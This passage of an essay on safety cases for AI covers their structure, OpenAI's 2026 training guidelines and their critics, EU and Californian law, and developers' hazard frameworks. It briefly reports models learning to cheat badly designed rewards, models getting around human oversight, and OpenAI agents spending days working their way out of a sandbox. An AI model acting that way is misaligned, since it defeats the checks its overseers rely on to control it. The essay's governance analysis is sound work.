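A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the risks of using a system for a particular purpose in a particular setting are acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable AI should also be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

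One branch of a safety case for the health chatbot might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A user in immediate danger always has contact with somebody able to help, or a quick way to get it |
| Argument | The chatbot keeps replying until a counsellor types a first message, and after a minute without one it offers to call an ambulance |
| Evidence | A red team sent 300 urgent messages while every counsellor was busy, and the chatbot responded correctly each time |
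| Limit of the evidence | The failure rate could still be about 1 percent, even for messages like these |
| Condition | The queue software and the language model stay the same |

The company forms the claim by restating a hazard as something it has to show doesn't happen. In the argument, it addresses the loss scenarios, such as the one in which "transfer accepted" silenced the chatbot. The red team then supplies evidence for or against the argument. If the 300 messages had produced two failures, the company would have to change the system or weaken the claim.

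Without the argument, a reader would know that 300 tests had gone well but not why the next one should go well too. Feakins and colleagues find the argument mistakenly left out of a published example for AI, which cites test results as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.

A safety case also has to define what it covers. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. If the boundary is too narrow, some risks go unaddressed, and if it is too wide, the engineers have to answer for things they can't control. Their safety arguments also usually cover intended use in the conditions the system was designed for, not attacks, so a conventional safety case for the chatbot might leave out the thief.

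Two companies can also easily miss a hazard when one builds its product on the other's model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* doesn't apply to businesses that do this, such as the health company. Even if the model's developer had an excellent safety case, nobody would have argued that the hand-over to a counsellor is safe.

### OpenAI's proposal and its critics

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, and a badly designed reward can teach it to cheat. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

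The details of OpenAI's guidelines address several failures described earlier. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that someone from another team must look for flaws in the argument, assess the risk separately and write a dissent, to which the training team must reply. The reviewers include a senior research manager, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that red teams should attack the sandboxes using versions of the model still in training, and that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

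Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, criticized AI safety cases before OpenAI's guidelines appeared. Their main complaint was that AI researchers had used the name but left out most of the method. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until the system is retired. Most AI safety cases instead argue at the end that tests found nothing dangerous. For an aircraft engine to be considered safe, it has to pass its tests, and engineers also have to show how their decisions throughout its development reduced the danger.

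They also found that researchers were vague about which hazards count. One influential framework considers only disasters that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which would leave out psychological harm from a flattering chatbot. They warn that without a continuing search for hazards, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision managers have already made.

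OpenAI's guidelines address part of this, because they apply before the model is finished and assign someone to disagree. But they start after pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, so they don't cover decisions about what to leave out of that text. Feakins and colleagues sketch a better argument, but no developer has tested it on a real system. They also concede that AI has few of the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements.

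Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, raises the more basic objection that nobody currently knows how to argue convincingly, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to agree, and dangerous work could continue with their approval. Westover also expects companies to run fewer revealing tests, such as cyber evaluations, if misbehaviour in one could halt a release. And a safety case about deployment would not stop somebody from stealing the model. As a stopgap, Westover prefers a simple legal limit, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research.

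The objection is convincing if only a safety case can slow a company down, but less convincing as a reason not to write one. Westover accepts that companies should assess risks, and a written argument with a written dissent gives outsiders something specific to dispute. Anyone can check whether a company has observed a six-month delay, but the delay treats careful and careless laboratories the same.

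### What the law requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring the two methods. Providers of high-risk systems, which include some medical products, will have to assess the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, have had to carry out adversarial testing and document it. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, under which developers carry out a structured search for risks, develop scenarios for how each could cause harm and, in most cases, use independent evaluators.

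California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects certain employees who report dangers, but not outside researchers. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary.

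| Rule | Method | Result | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk assessment that includes foreseeable misuse, by any technique | Remaining risk must be acceptable | Required |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Adversarial testing, with the details left open | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks | Required |
| California | Developer's choice | Developers must follow their own framework | Required |
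| NIST framework | Suggested | None | Suggested |

None of these rules requires developers to use STPA or specifies how many tests to run. A company could meet the literal requirement for "adversarial testing" with an afternoon of weak attacks, though a regulator might then question whether that was good enough.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's response to the Californian and European rules, covers catastrophic and systemic risks from models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only when the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. The laws therefore focus on very large harms, and a chatbot that slowly discourages one person from seeing a doctor could easily fall below their thresholds.

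More detailed standards are on the way. The ISO/IEC document on red teaming was still unfinished when DIN last listed it. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now appear earlier, while models are still in development, and that several existing practices have not kept up. The institute wants to help develop practices that could later become standards, but does not seek to impose requirements.

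OpenAI has also proposed a standard based on results. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross an agreed level of capability. At the first level, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model does. The levels would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits.

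### How developers choose their hazards

Developers' own frameworks cover how to respond to listed dangers more fully than how to identify them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these frameworks set conditions for halting development or deployment and specify when to evaluate a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to sufficiently reducing the risk before it deploys a model with a "High" capability. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must also be in place during development. OpenAI's own leaders decide whether the company has met these requirements, with oversight from a board committee.

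OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will track a capability if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself met all five criteria. The criteria keep the list manageable, but they exclude some of the harms that testers are most likely to miss, because a harm that nobody can measure yet does not qualify, however serious it is. Long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards did not qualify in April 2025, so OpenAI put them in a separate research category, and fifteen months later its agents spent days working their way out of a sandbox.

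Under established safety standards, as Ziosi and colleagues describe them, a company begins with the system's purpose, its likely users and the conditions in which they will use it, and these choices determine which harms receive attention. OpenAI begins with what the model can do. That is understandable for a model with millions of uses, but an analyst who starts from "the model can write exploits" will probably never consider the lonely widower.

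### Should the rules prescribe methods?

The case against requiring specific methods by law is that nobody knows which work best. Ziosi and colleagues point to a lack of stable scientific consensus, and a technique written into law in 2026 could be obsolete before a court considers it. Prescribed tests also encourage people to do the minimum, like the testers in China who checked a chatbot against thousands of sensitive terms. British safety regulation mostly avoids prescribing methods. It sets goals and leaves companies to argue how they have met them, which is why it uses safety cases.

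But a goal is useful only if someone can check whether a company has met it. For common failures, a regulator can do this by running a few thousand tests. Showing that a harm occurs less than once in 100,000 conversations would take about 300,000 tests in which it never occurs, and even those would not cover an attacker who adapts. The regulator can't check the result in such cases, so it has to examine how the company searched for the danger. If the law requires only a document, the company also decides how thoroughly to search.

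Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems into those that reflect scientific disagreement, those that reflect a conflict with established risk management, and those that reflect a failure to do what experts already agree on. This suggests that where experts disagree, for example about which attacks to try, the law could require companies to publish what they did, including the number of independent trials and the instructions to testers. It could also require companies to do the work that experts largely agree is needed. For example, a regulator could require the health company to list its foreseeable misuses, say what would make it reopen the list, and name the person who can switch the chatbot off at any hour, without having to choose between STPA and FMEA.
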